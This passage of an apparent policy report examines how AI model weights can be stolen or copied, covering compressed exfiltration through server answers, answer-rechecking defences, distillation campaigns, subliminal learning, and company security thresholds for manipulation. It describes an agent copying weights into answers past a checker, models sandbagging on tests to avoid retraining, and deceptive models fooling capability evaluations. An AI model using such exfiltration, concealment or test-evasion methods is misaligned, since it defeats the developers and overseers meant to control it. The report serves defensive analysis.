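Companies already compress models up to about fourfold to run them more cheaply. Brown and colleagues realised that a thief could compress a model further, because he could repair much of the damage by retraining it. They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion weights, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% as many as in its original training. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9. Random weights given the same retraining scored 25.6, about as well as guessing, so the compressed weights must have preserved the knowledge.

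The paper calls this sixteenfold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. It also suggests that 160-fold compression may be possible for larger models. The researchers based that figure on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-weight model matched the originals, and did not test whether the compressed model still worked. In their test on a seven-billion-weight model, compression to about 1.5 bits per weight cut the score from 70.5 to 48.5, but they had retrained it on only a twentieth as much text. It is sensible to plan for sixteenfold compression and to treat 160-fold as speculative.

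Brown and colleagues also modelled a complete theft. Their attacker controls a server that answers customers and smuggles the weights out in answers to his own fake accounts. The target has 1.8 trillion weights, and he compresses it 32-fold. He has at most 200,000 accounts a day, and hidden data makes up at most a tenth of what they receive. If the developer has a chance *p* of detecting him each day, his chance of finishing a theft of *T* days unnoticed is

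(1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>.

They set *p* at 0.1%. Using their upper limits for accounts and hidden data, the formulas give these results:

| Daily output per user | Time, uncompressed | Chance of success | Time, compressed 32-fold | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| Also 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.4 hours | Over 99.9% |
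| Also 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | Over 99.9% | 7 minutes | Over 99.9% |

The percentages depend heavily on the guess of 0.1%. The model also assumes that a more active attacker is no easier to detect, which is implausible for one running 200,000 fake accounts. Compression this strong degrades performance. At 0.58 bits per weight, slightly milder than 32-fold compression, the small Qwen model lost eight points on MMLU.

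The differences between the rows are more reliable, and they show that the type of output matters at least as much as compression. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that produce images, sound and video, so that the language-model servers need only enough capacity for text.

They also tried three ways of changing the weights. One was to retrain the model to make its weights harder to compress, but this made compression only 3% to 10% harder. Even if a compressed file were 10% larger, an 11.6-day theft would take only about a day longer.

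Another defence was to alter the weights on the server at intervals, in ways that cancel out and leave the model's answers unchanged, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. But Brown and colleagues found that a thief could convert the pieces to a common form, though rebuilding a whole model was much harder than rebuilding one layer. They judged the method insufficient on its own. Any defence that rearranges weights without encrypting them may have the same weakness.

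They preferred a watermark, a faint pattern in the weights that records the time and the server. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without error after the model was trained further. They did not test whether someone could deliberately remove it. A watermark could show an investigator where a leaked copy came from, but it does not prevent theft. It would help most against a criminal who posted the weights online, and very little against an intelligence service that kept them secret.

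### Rechecking the model's answers

A public service may have to send out more data than a safe limit allows. Rinberg and colleagues propose checking that the service's answers contain only what the model would have written. A language model generates each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. The same model, question and seed nearly always produce the same tokens, so an intruder who hides data in an answer has to change some of those tokens.

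In this scheme, the developer records every question, answer and seed. A separate server takes a random sample of these records, recomputes which token the model should have chosen at each point, and flags tokens that an untampered run would be unlikely to produce. Checking an answer takes much less computing time than generating it, because the separate server can process the finished answer in one pass, whereas the original server had to write it token by token.

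The match is not perfect, because small differences in the order of calculations occasionally change a token. In experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, this left more than one plausible token at about 2% of positions. An intruder could hide information in the choice between those tokens, so the team calculated the most that could be hidden by any method without the server flagging the tokens.

The tests used four open-weight models with between 3 billion and 30 billion weights, 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, an intruder could use less than 0.5% of the original capacity undetected, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. Stealing a one-terabyte model through about a terabyte of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

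That estimate holds only if the weights cannot be compressed. If the thief first compressed them sixteenfold, he would need 12.5 days instead of 200. That is still far longer than the hour and a half he would need without the checks, but it gives the security team much less time to find him.

The false-alarm rate is unclear because Rinberg and colleagues give it as under 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. An honest 500-token answer has about a 5% chance of containing at least one flagged token if the rate is 0.01% per token, and an over 99% chance if it is 1%. At either rate, the security team would have to look for patterns across users or machines, and the paper leaves open how best to combine the flags.

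Sampling reduces the work of checking answers for hidden data. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. The required sample size does not grow with the size of the service.

An intruder may be able to get more data out of a busy commercial service than the experiments suggest. When Rinberg and colleagues put one question to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed, the answers diverged at about 5% of points, compared with 0.2% for a Llama model on their own machine. Their tests also left out a common technique for faster answers, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to accept or reject. They expect their method to work with this technique, though some versions of it could let more data through.

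The scheme is meant to help a developer move from SL3 to SL4. It should slow down a skilled intruder who controls the servers that answer customers, as long as the intruder cannot touch the checking server, alter the records, influence the seeds or predict the sample. Someone with administrator access to the whole network might be able to do all of these, so the checking server needs its own staff and strong isolation. Confidential computing could provide some of that isolation. The checks do not protect against thefts that bypass the answers, such as an upload from an employee's laptop.

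Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme also offers no defence if the model's own behaviour includes revealing the weights, an exception that matters for models that may deceive. Suppose an agent had permission to read the weights file and copied parts of it into its answers. The checking server, running the same model on the same input, would produce the same text and raise no alarm. A limit on outgoing data would still slow the agent down.

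## Copying a model through its answers

A developer that keeps its weights perfectly secure still sends the model's answers to customers. Anyone who collects enough of those answers can train another model on them, a technique called distillation. This requires access to the service but not to the weights.

### How distillation works

The copier starts with a weaker model of his own, the "student". He sends a large set of questions to the stronger model, the "teacher", and saves its answers. He then adjusts the student's weights until it predicts those answers well. For a question *x* and an answer made up of tokens *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and so on, training lowers the sum

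−∑<sub>*t*</sub> log *p*(*y<sub>t</sub>* | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub>),

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each token after reading everything before it. The sum would be zero if the student predicted every token with certainty.

Developers routinely distil their own models, using a "teacher" model to train a smaller, cheaper "student". The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an association of leading developers, calls distillation authorised if it happens within one company or under a permissive licence. An authorised distiller may see the teacher's probabilities or internal signals as well as its text. Outsiders usually see only the text, and training on it often breaks the terms of use. They can also ask the teacher to grade the student's work and explain the grade, or to correct a draft chain of reasoning.

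The method is attractive because it is cheap. Copying abilities that a model gained through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) costs far less than the original training, according to Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*.

The protections around the weights do not stop someone from copying a model through its answers. Encryption is irrelevant, and a server that rechecks answers for hidden data would pass all of them, because they are genuine. A limit on outgoing data hardly matters either, because the answers are small compared with the weights and leave as ordinary customer traffic. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies. If each answer was 1,000 tokens long, or about four kilobytes of text, they would total 64 gigabytes, about 3% of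 a two-terabyte weights file.

### The September 2026 warning

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of making distillation the "critical core" of their work on new models. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026) puts the total at billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The table combines their account with Anthropic's earlier count. Its Z.AI entry follows Pogorelec (2026), *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*.

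| Company | US models it copied from | Abilities it wanted | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok | Reasoning, legal tasks, writing | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | 18 models, including Claude Fable 5 | Software engineering, mathematics | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Versions of Claude and Gemini | Reasoning, software engineering | Over 13 million |
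| Alibaba | Versions of Claude, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer-service dialogue | Not given |
| StepFun | Versions of Claude and GPT-5 | Coding, work as an agent | Not given |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning | Not given |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The companies reached it through resellers known as "transfer stations" and through pools of premium subscriptions. If a developer blocked one route, their software switched to another. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with unrelated customers' requests mixed in as cover. Anthropic also caught MiniMax's campaign while it was in progress. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

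The evidence of large-scale copying is fairly strong. Anthropic traced accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, though it published only a summary of this evidence. The claim that distillation is the core of these companies' work is harder to assess. DeepSeek reports training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion copied tokens would be less than 0.1% of the total. A small amount of good data can matter a great deal late in training, but the volume alone does not show that it did here.

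Some of the agencies' details are also puzzling. They say DeepSeek copied from the listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, before any of the Claude models on the list, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not come out until September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI releases under a permissive licence, so training on its answers would count as authorised under the Frontier Model Forum's definition.

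The agencies say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the copying. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that this is an inference and that the advisory presents no direct evidence that the state directed the copying.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to requests for comment. The commerce ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

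*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, had already answered a similar charge in July. He wrote that Fable 5 went public on 1 July and Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 15 July, so the charge would mean that Moonshot had trained a leading model in 15 days. But Anthropic first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, so the gap was up to five weeks. That is too short to build a model from scratch, but it could be long enough to add copied answers in the last stage of training. The agencies claim only that Moonshot used "significant" data from Fable 5.

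### What passes to the copy

A student model learns best what the teacher model's answers display. Persuasive technique is visible in the text, so a copier could ask for thousands of sales letters or replies to a doubtful customer and train on them. The teacher might refuse to write a fraudulent email, but it would write an honest appeal for money, which takes much of the same skill. The copier would not learn from the answers alone which letters had worked on real people.

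None of the six companies is accused of trying to copy an ability to deceive. The closest case is DeepSeek, which, according to Anthropic, had Claude write "censorship-safe" replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek did this to train its models to steer conversations away from those subjects. If so, DeepSeek used Claude to produce examples of a behaviour that Claude did not normally show.

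Safeguards transfer less well than capabilities. The copy lacks the developer's filters and account bans, as it would if someone stole the weights. Refusing dangerous requests is part of the model's own behavior, but the student model learns it only if the training data includes refusals, which a copier has good reason to remove. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a distilled model may code well while having learned little, if any, of its teacher's safety training. *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Axios, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April 2026 that such copying can remove the guardrails meant to keep a model "truth-seeking". The copier can add new safeguards.

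### Subliminal learning

Some traits can pass to a student through data that seems unrelated to them. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment and looked for the effect's limits. They told a teacher model that it loved wolves, for example, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers and trained a student on 10,000 of the rest. In one version, when they asked the student about its favourite animal, the share of replies mentioning a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

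Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depends on teacher and student starting from the same base model. A little algebra suggests why. Let the student have the base model's weights, and let the teacher's weights differ from them by a small amount *d*. If the matrix *J* describes how the model's outputs change when its weights do, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *Jd*. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction *J*<sup>T</sup>*Jd*. The part of that movement that points towards the teacher is proportional to

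*d*<sup>T</sup>*J*<sup>T</sup>*Jd* = |*Jd*|²,

which is never negative. So whatever the training data is about, imitating the teacher tends to pull the student's weights towards the teacher's, and the teacher's other traits may come along. If the two models began from different weights, *d* is not small and the argument fails.

The effect is fragile, however. Nief and colleagues got it with LoRA, a training method that uses little compute because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to add to them. The effect disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the opening instructions. Students trained with a line introducing them as ChatGPT mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of replies when tested with the same line, but in about 1% when the line introduced them as Qwen. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in GPT-4o using OpenAI's retraining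 service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service works, so the LoRA explanation may not cover every case.

If a Chinese company trains its own model on Claude's answers, a deceptive habit probably won't pass by the hidden route, because the two models have different origins. It could still pass through the visible content of the answers. If the teacher flatters its users, the student will learn to flatter too, which is deception under Park and colleagues' definition. The hidden route is more likely when a developer distils its own models. It could also work for a thief who stole an older version of a model and trained it on a newer version's answers.

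Cloud and colleagues reported that misaligned behaviour, as well as a fondness for animals, could pass through lists of numbers. It is much less certain that a tendency to deceive would do so in a realistic setting. The dependence on opening instructions is a particular worry, because a trait that appears only after one line of text acts like a hidden trigger, and a safety test that used a different line would miss it. However, Redwood Research suggests that developers might use distillation to remove misalignment by copying a suspect model's abilities into a cleaner one. A copied model could therefore be more or less honest than its teacher.

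### Defences and their costs

The agencies recommend that developers watch for suspicious accounts and prompts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, and share their findings with one another and with cloud companies. Developers also check customers' identities, limit use and hide the model's reasoning. *DistillGuard*, a paper on testing such defences, calls them "fragmented and unevaluated", so their benefits are harder to describe than their drawbacks.

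Identity checks make it harder to open thousands of false accounts, though a reseller can hide who the final customer is. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types fraudsters had exploited most. Students and small research groups also rely on these accounts, and may find it harder than a large company to prove who they are.

Per-account usage limits would have to be very strict to work. Anthropic's figures work out to an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per fraudulent account. Spread evenly over three months, that is about seven a day, well below what many paying customers need. The real traffic was surely less even, so some accounts would exceed a limit, but the copier could respond by opening more.

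Looking for coordinated accounts is more promising. Anthropic noticed shared payment methods, synchronised timing and the same narrow kind of prompt arriving tens of thousands of times. The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose 24,000 of a service's ten million accounts are fraudulent, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts. It would flag about 22,800 fraudulent accounts and 99,800 honest ones. Combining several signs would reduce the share of false alarms, but could still flag people testing a model for deception, who also send thousands of nearly identical prompts, often from several accounts.

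Many developers now show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it, because full reasoning is excellent training material. To get around this, DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for outside researchers to detect deception, because the chain of thought is one of the few places where a model's intention to mislead may be visible.

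Altering answers is the most troubling of these measures. SecureWorld explains that the agencies want developers to give suspected copiers shallower reasoning or a different style without telling them, because a copier who knew would change accounts. A wrongly suspected customer would pay for a worse model and believe it was the normal one, which is very close to Park and colleagues' definition of deception. The agencies say that developers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. This protects only researchers the developer has recognised, so an independent researcher could publish measurements of a model that no ordinary customer uses.

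Sharing information between companies would help against copiers who spread their requests over several services. But SecureWorld notes that the advisory does not specify who should organise this or what legal protection the companies would have. Sharing would also spread customers' data more widely than they expect.

### Whether copying answers is theft

Kratsios accused Moonshot in July of "stealing proprietary US technology". According to Shen, several AI experts replied that a model's output is not copyrighted, so copying it is not theft of intellectual property. Their copyright argument is strong, because American law requires a human author. Trade-secret law fits better. It forbids obtaining a secret by misrepresentation but permits reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it functions. Opening thousands of accounts in false names looks like misrepresentation, but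 the developer would still have to show that the copier obtained something secret. That is easier to show for hidden reasoning than for answers sold to the public.

Breach of contract is the simplest complaint, and in its account Anthropic accuses the companies of violating its terms of service. American developers are also in an awkward position as accusers, because artists, authors and media organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

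A security duty does not depend on the answers to these questions, because it would apply to the developer, not the copier. The argument for including distillation is that it can do much the same harm as stealing the model itself, by giving someone the model's deceptive abilities without its safeguards. Thiergart and colleagues already list outputs that could be used for distillation among the assets a developer at the highest security level should protect.

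A developer can reasonably promise to keep a file secret, but not that nobody will learn from the answers it sells to millions of people. Filtering out risky answers would not work for deception, because a model can learn persuasion from any well-written letter. Requiring developers to prevent distillation altogether would amount to banning them from selling access.

A narrower duty would be workable. The law could require developers to verify customers who buy in bulk, look for coordinated accounts and report large copying campaigns to the authorities. It should state this duty separately from the duty to protect weights, because the two need different measures and developers can fully comply only with the duty to protect weights.

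Distillation also weakens the case for protecting a model's weights only because the model can deceive, since it can narrow the gap between closed models and those anyone can download. DeepSeek and Alibaba release the weights of many of their models, so any capability they copy successfully soon becomes available to fraudsters too. The case is stronger for a model that its developer uses only internally, because outsiders can't collect its answers to train on.

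## Deciding which models need which protection

A law that requires models to be protected against theft must specify which fact about a model determines whether the duty applies and how strict it is. Park and colleagues chose deceptive capability. Lawmakers could instead use general capability, meaning how well a model does across many kinds of work, including dangerous ones such as hacking. Another option is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

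Compute is the easiest to apply, because a developer knows it before training starts and no model can fake it. A common estimate for language models is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. EU law, for instance, attaches a presumption to models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The trouble is that a fixed figure goes out of date. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as it did on average from 2012 to 2023, then two years later a developer can match a 10<sup>25</sup> model with about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and stay well below the line.

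Capability thresholds do not drift in this way, but someone has to measure the capability. Leading developers already do this under safety frameworks they wrote themselves, one of which links manipulation directly to the security of model weights.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, sets out "critical capability levels", abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company took no precautions. It recommends a level of security for the model's weights for each one.

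In September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which added a capability level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and does not list the contexts or quantify "severe".

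The definition does not mention falsehood, so an honest model could reach the threshold if it were extraordinarily persuasive. A system that lies only in a board game could not reach it. The threshold is also high. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3 Pro more than tripled the odds of people switching sides on an investment, but Google DeepMind reported in November 2025 that the model had not reached the threshold.

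Google DeepMind recommends "security level 2+" for a model that reaches the threshold. Earlier versions of its framework recommended RAND's SL2, which is designed to stop professional hackers looking for easy victims. The plus sign stands for extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Examples include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks on staff with sensitive access, attack tests that imitate a strong adversary, and a round-the-clock search for intruders. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the change because companies increasingly recognise insiders as a serious risk.

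On RAND's scale, insiders and crime syndicates belong to SL3. Google DeepMind follows RAND's goals but not its lists of measures, so it can mix levels like this. But it doesn't mention controls that stop one person from reaching the weights alone, or controls against copying data out, until its level 3. A company could therefore meet level 2+ even though a single dishonest engineer could still steal the weights.

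### Two reasons for going no higher

Google DeepMind goes no higher than security level 2+ because, it says, harm from manipulation unfolds at a "lower velocity" and society has workable defences against it. In its view, both points count against security measures that would substantially slow innovation.

The point about speed applies better to propaganda than to fraud. An influence campaign usually has to build an audience before it can persuade anyone, whereas a fraudster may need only one convincing conversation. Slow harm is less dangerous only if someone can use the extra time to respond, and a developer cannot recall a stolen copy and may not know that it exists.

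A better argument for the same conclusion is that if the harm takes years to build up, most of it occurs after free models have caught up with the stolen one.

Theft would leave some social defences intact and remove others. A bank that holds back a suspicious payment protects its customer no matter whose model wrote the message. But the exposure of the 2026 influence campaigns relied heavily on OpenAI's own logs, and OpenAI would have no logs from a thief's private copy. Google DeepMind does not specify which defences it is counting on.

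It also recommends 2+ for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but for a different reason. The modestly equipped groups who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be capable of an OC3 operation to steal it. The same argument only partly holds for manipulation. Level 2+ should stop many of the thefts that fraudsters could attempt, but states, which also run influence campaigns, could probably get past it. On balance, 2+ seems about right for manipulation by today's models, but mainly because substitutes are so easy to get. That could change quickly if closed models pulled ahead of open ones.

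The level is only a recommendation. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security if other companies protect similar models no better, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The company argues that its recommendations do little for society unless the whole field adopts them. This is right when other companies' models are close substitutes, but it also means that careless rivals can lower the standard for everyone. A law binding all developers would largely solve that problem, at least within one country.

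Another weakness is that a model can sit on Google DeepMind's servers for months before its full assessment, and a thief could take it during that time. The company runs this assessment before a new model's first external release. It says it manages risk throughout development and often applies precautions before a model reaches a threshold.

### Research ability and stealth

Google DeepMind recommends stronger protection for models that can do AI research. If a model has accelerated AI progress substantially beyond the historical rate, its weights should be protected at level 3. If it could fully automate the work of any Google team devoted to improving AI, at roughly the same cost, its weights should be protected at level 4, which may add isolation of the weights and tighter data-centre security.

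Google DeepMind assigns level 4 security to models that can automate AI research, because a thief with enough computing power could use one to build more powerful models and soon gain the other dangerous abilities. It accepts substantial harm to innovation in order to protect these models, but not to protect models that are only highly manipulative. A highly manipulative model that could also automate AI research would therefore get level 4 because of its research ability alone.

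Google DeepMind has a separate threshold for models that might deceive their own developers. It concerns stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight) and situational awareness (the ability to discover and use details of the setting in which the model is running). A model reaches the threshold if, without extra precautions, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The company then reassesses the risk periodically and may add safeguards such as monitoring the chain of thought. However, it requires only "adequate" security for the weights and does not specify a level. Existing measures can count as adequate, as can security that matches that of comparable models elsewhere.

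This is one of the framework's new "tracked" levels, which cover significant but not severe harm. Earlier versions had exploratory critical levels for what Flynn and colleagues describe as the point when a model "starts to think deceptively". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new definition "notably vague", because nobody can tell which tests would show that a model had reached the level, and considers this arguably the most important tracked level to get right.

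The lack of a security level is odd, since a model that can evade oversight is presumably among the most likely to succeed at self-exfiltration. Google DeepMind says its security measures also guard against self-exfiltration, but it says this about models that do AI research, and it acknowledges that RAND did not design its scale for that threat.

### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI once treated persuasion as a possible reason for tighter security. Under the trial version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI graded models from low to critical on hacking, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Critical persuasion meant content that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. A grade of high in any category required the company to harden its security against theft. But OpenAI graded persuasion no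 higher than medium in models such as GPT-4o and o1, so persuasion appears never to have triggered this requirement.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) removed persuasion from the list. To qualify, a danger now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet these criteria, but did not say which one it failed. It argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for models and users and its investigations of misuse.

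Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to respond to persuasion but did not think this let OpenAI "off the hook". His case is strong when it comes to theft, because OpenAI's replacements for the threshold work only on its own service and can't restrain someone who has the weights.

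Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to secure a model's weights if the model has high capability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement. Deception appears only among the "research categories", which OpenAI studies but does not track. These include sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving a monitor. Findings in these categories lead to better tests or sturdier safeguards, not to stronger protection of the weights.

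OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. But it must announce the change, show that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards stricter than the other company's. Google DeepMind's similar exception has no such conditions.

OpenAI (2026) covered manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework has three capability tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, because OpenAI expects monitoring after release to work better than tests before it. The tiers for loss of control take account of a model's ability to deceive. However, the framework describes a single set of protections for weights, such as encryption and approval by several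 people, and does not vary it by tier, so in effect any frontier model gets the same protections.

In practice, hacking led OpenAI to tighten its security. In August 2026, it found that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for hacking, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that all work with Astra now required the strictest safeguards. The safeguards announced that month also include more work on deception in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. The company is also rewriting its rules, most of which date from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

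### The other companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now at version 3.4, in effect since 8 July. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the commitments in an earlier version. In that version, a model that could help with chemical or biological weapons gets at least "ASL-3" protection, which includes security controls. The threshold closest to deception covers models capable of serious sabotage, for which Anthropic promises to describe the model's abilities and how it monitors them. For models that automate research, Anthropic promises to pursue the goals in its public roadmap, and it lists preventing theft of its models among the roadmap's main subjects.

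Anthropic covers manipulation in a separate compliance framework from December 2025. In its summary of the framework, Anthropic mentions capability tiers for manipulation and other risks, as well as the protection of model weights, but does not link the tiers to that protection.

For several other companies, the available comparisons date from 2025. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that 11 policies included measures to secure weights but only nine included capability thresholds. NVIDIA's and Cohere's policies had the security measures but no thresholds. The table uses the versions of Meta's and xAI's policies in the Future of Life Institute's comparison, *Indicator Risk Identification* (November 2025), and either company may have changed its policy since.

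| Company and version | Manipulation or deception | What triggers security for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 (April 2026) | Thresholds for manipulation and for stealth | Manipulation (level 2+), weapons, hacking, AI research; "adequate" security for stealth |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Deception studied, persuasion dropped | Biology and chemistry, hacking, self-improvement |
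| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Manipulation without tiers; deception within loss of control | Being a covered frontier model |
| Anthropic, 3.0 (2026; now 3.4) | Threshold for sabotage | Chemical and biological weapons; roadmap goals for automated research |
| Meta, 1.1 (July 2025) | None | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons |
| xAI (August 2025) | Limit on a model's rate of dishonesty | None in particular: a general promise to stop thieves other than states |
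| G42 (2025) | No threshold | Biological threats, hacking |
| NVIDIA (2025) | Manipulation listed as a risk | Frontier-level capability |

xAI comes closest to a numerical rule about deception. It will not deploy a model that lies half the time or more on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. But this is a condition for release, and a model that fails it does not get better protection against theft. In these versions, Google DeepMind is the only one of the seven companies for which manipulation triggers a particular level of security.

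### When a model can fool the test

Any threshold for deceptive capability is flawed because the test measures the same ability a model would need to cheat on it. Thresholds for chemistry mostly avoid this problem.

Let *a* be a model's true ability to deceive and *h* the part of it that the model hides during testing. The measured score is

*m* = *a* − *h*.

For most abilities, there is little reason to expect *h* to grow with *a*. A model that gets better at chemistry does not automatically get better at hiding that ability. With deception, *h* may well grow, and if it grows faster than *a*, the score falls as the real ability rises. Suppose the threshold for tighter security is 60. A model with an ability of 65 that can hide 2 points scores 63 and gets the tighter security, while a model with an ability of 85 that can hide 30 points scores 55 and does not.

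A model would also have to recognise the test and tend to hold back. There is some evidence that models can do both. In 2024 the testing company Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplication problems. The model solved 99% when it had reason to do well, and 34% when documents it had read implied that a high score would lead to retraining that removed the skill. The researchers had set up this incentive, so the result does not show how often models hold back in ordinary tests. Holding back slightly on a persuasion test is also harder to detect than holding back on arithmetic, because nobody knows in advance how persuasive the model should be.

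OpenAI's tiers for loss of control have the same problem. A model at the second tier can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods", so it can evade many of the tests that would place it in that tier.

Developers can make it harder for a model to hold back on a persuasion test by first retraining a copy of it, with a reward for each person whose mind it changes. To hide its ability, the model would then have to resist the training as well. This is worth doing in any case, because a thief would retrain the model too. But it is expensive when the test needs thousands of human volunteers, and a developer cannot be sure that it has brought out all of the model's abilities. OpenAI therefore treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

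The developer could also add a safety margin by acting at a score of 60 − *M* instead of waiting for 60. This works as long as no model hides more than *M* points. Google DeepMind's "alert thresholds" are a margin of this kind, but they allow for progress between assessments, not for concealment. OpenAI proposes a "conservative upper bound" on what a sandbagging model would have scored honestly, but it does not explain how to calculate one, and the developer does not know the honest score.

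The more practical kind of margin is to protect a model unless its developer can rule out that it has passed the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had passed the relevant weapons threshold, though it had not established that it had. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold for the same reason. For deception, though, this rule would soon cover every capable model, because no test can rule out abilities that a model is good enough to hide, and the only way to tell which models are good enough is by their general capability.

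The main argument for basing security on general capability is that it is much harder for a model to conceal than deceptive capability. During the main part of training, the developer continually measures how well the model predicts text and adjusts the weights whenever it does badly, so training would soon remove any tendency to predict poorly on purpose. To hide its general capability, the model would also have to do badly at the programming and office work that customers pay for, and the developer would notice.

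General capability is still an imperfect guide to deception. Persuasiveness seems to depend less on a model's size than on how many facts it offers, and retraining can improve it cheaply. General capability should therefore set the minimum level of security, and tests for deception should be able to raise that level but never lower it. A model that hid its abilities in those tests would still get the security that its general capability calls for. A developer would also have less reason to make its own tests too easy, though a bad result could still cost it money.

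### Four models

The choice of trigger makes no difference for some models and decides the matter for others.

| Model | Deceptive capability | General capability | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier chatbot | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Small model tuned for scams | Covered, if anyone tests it | Not covered | Not covered |
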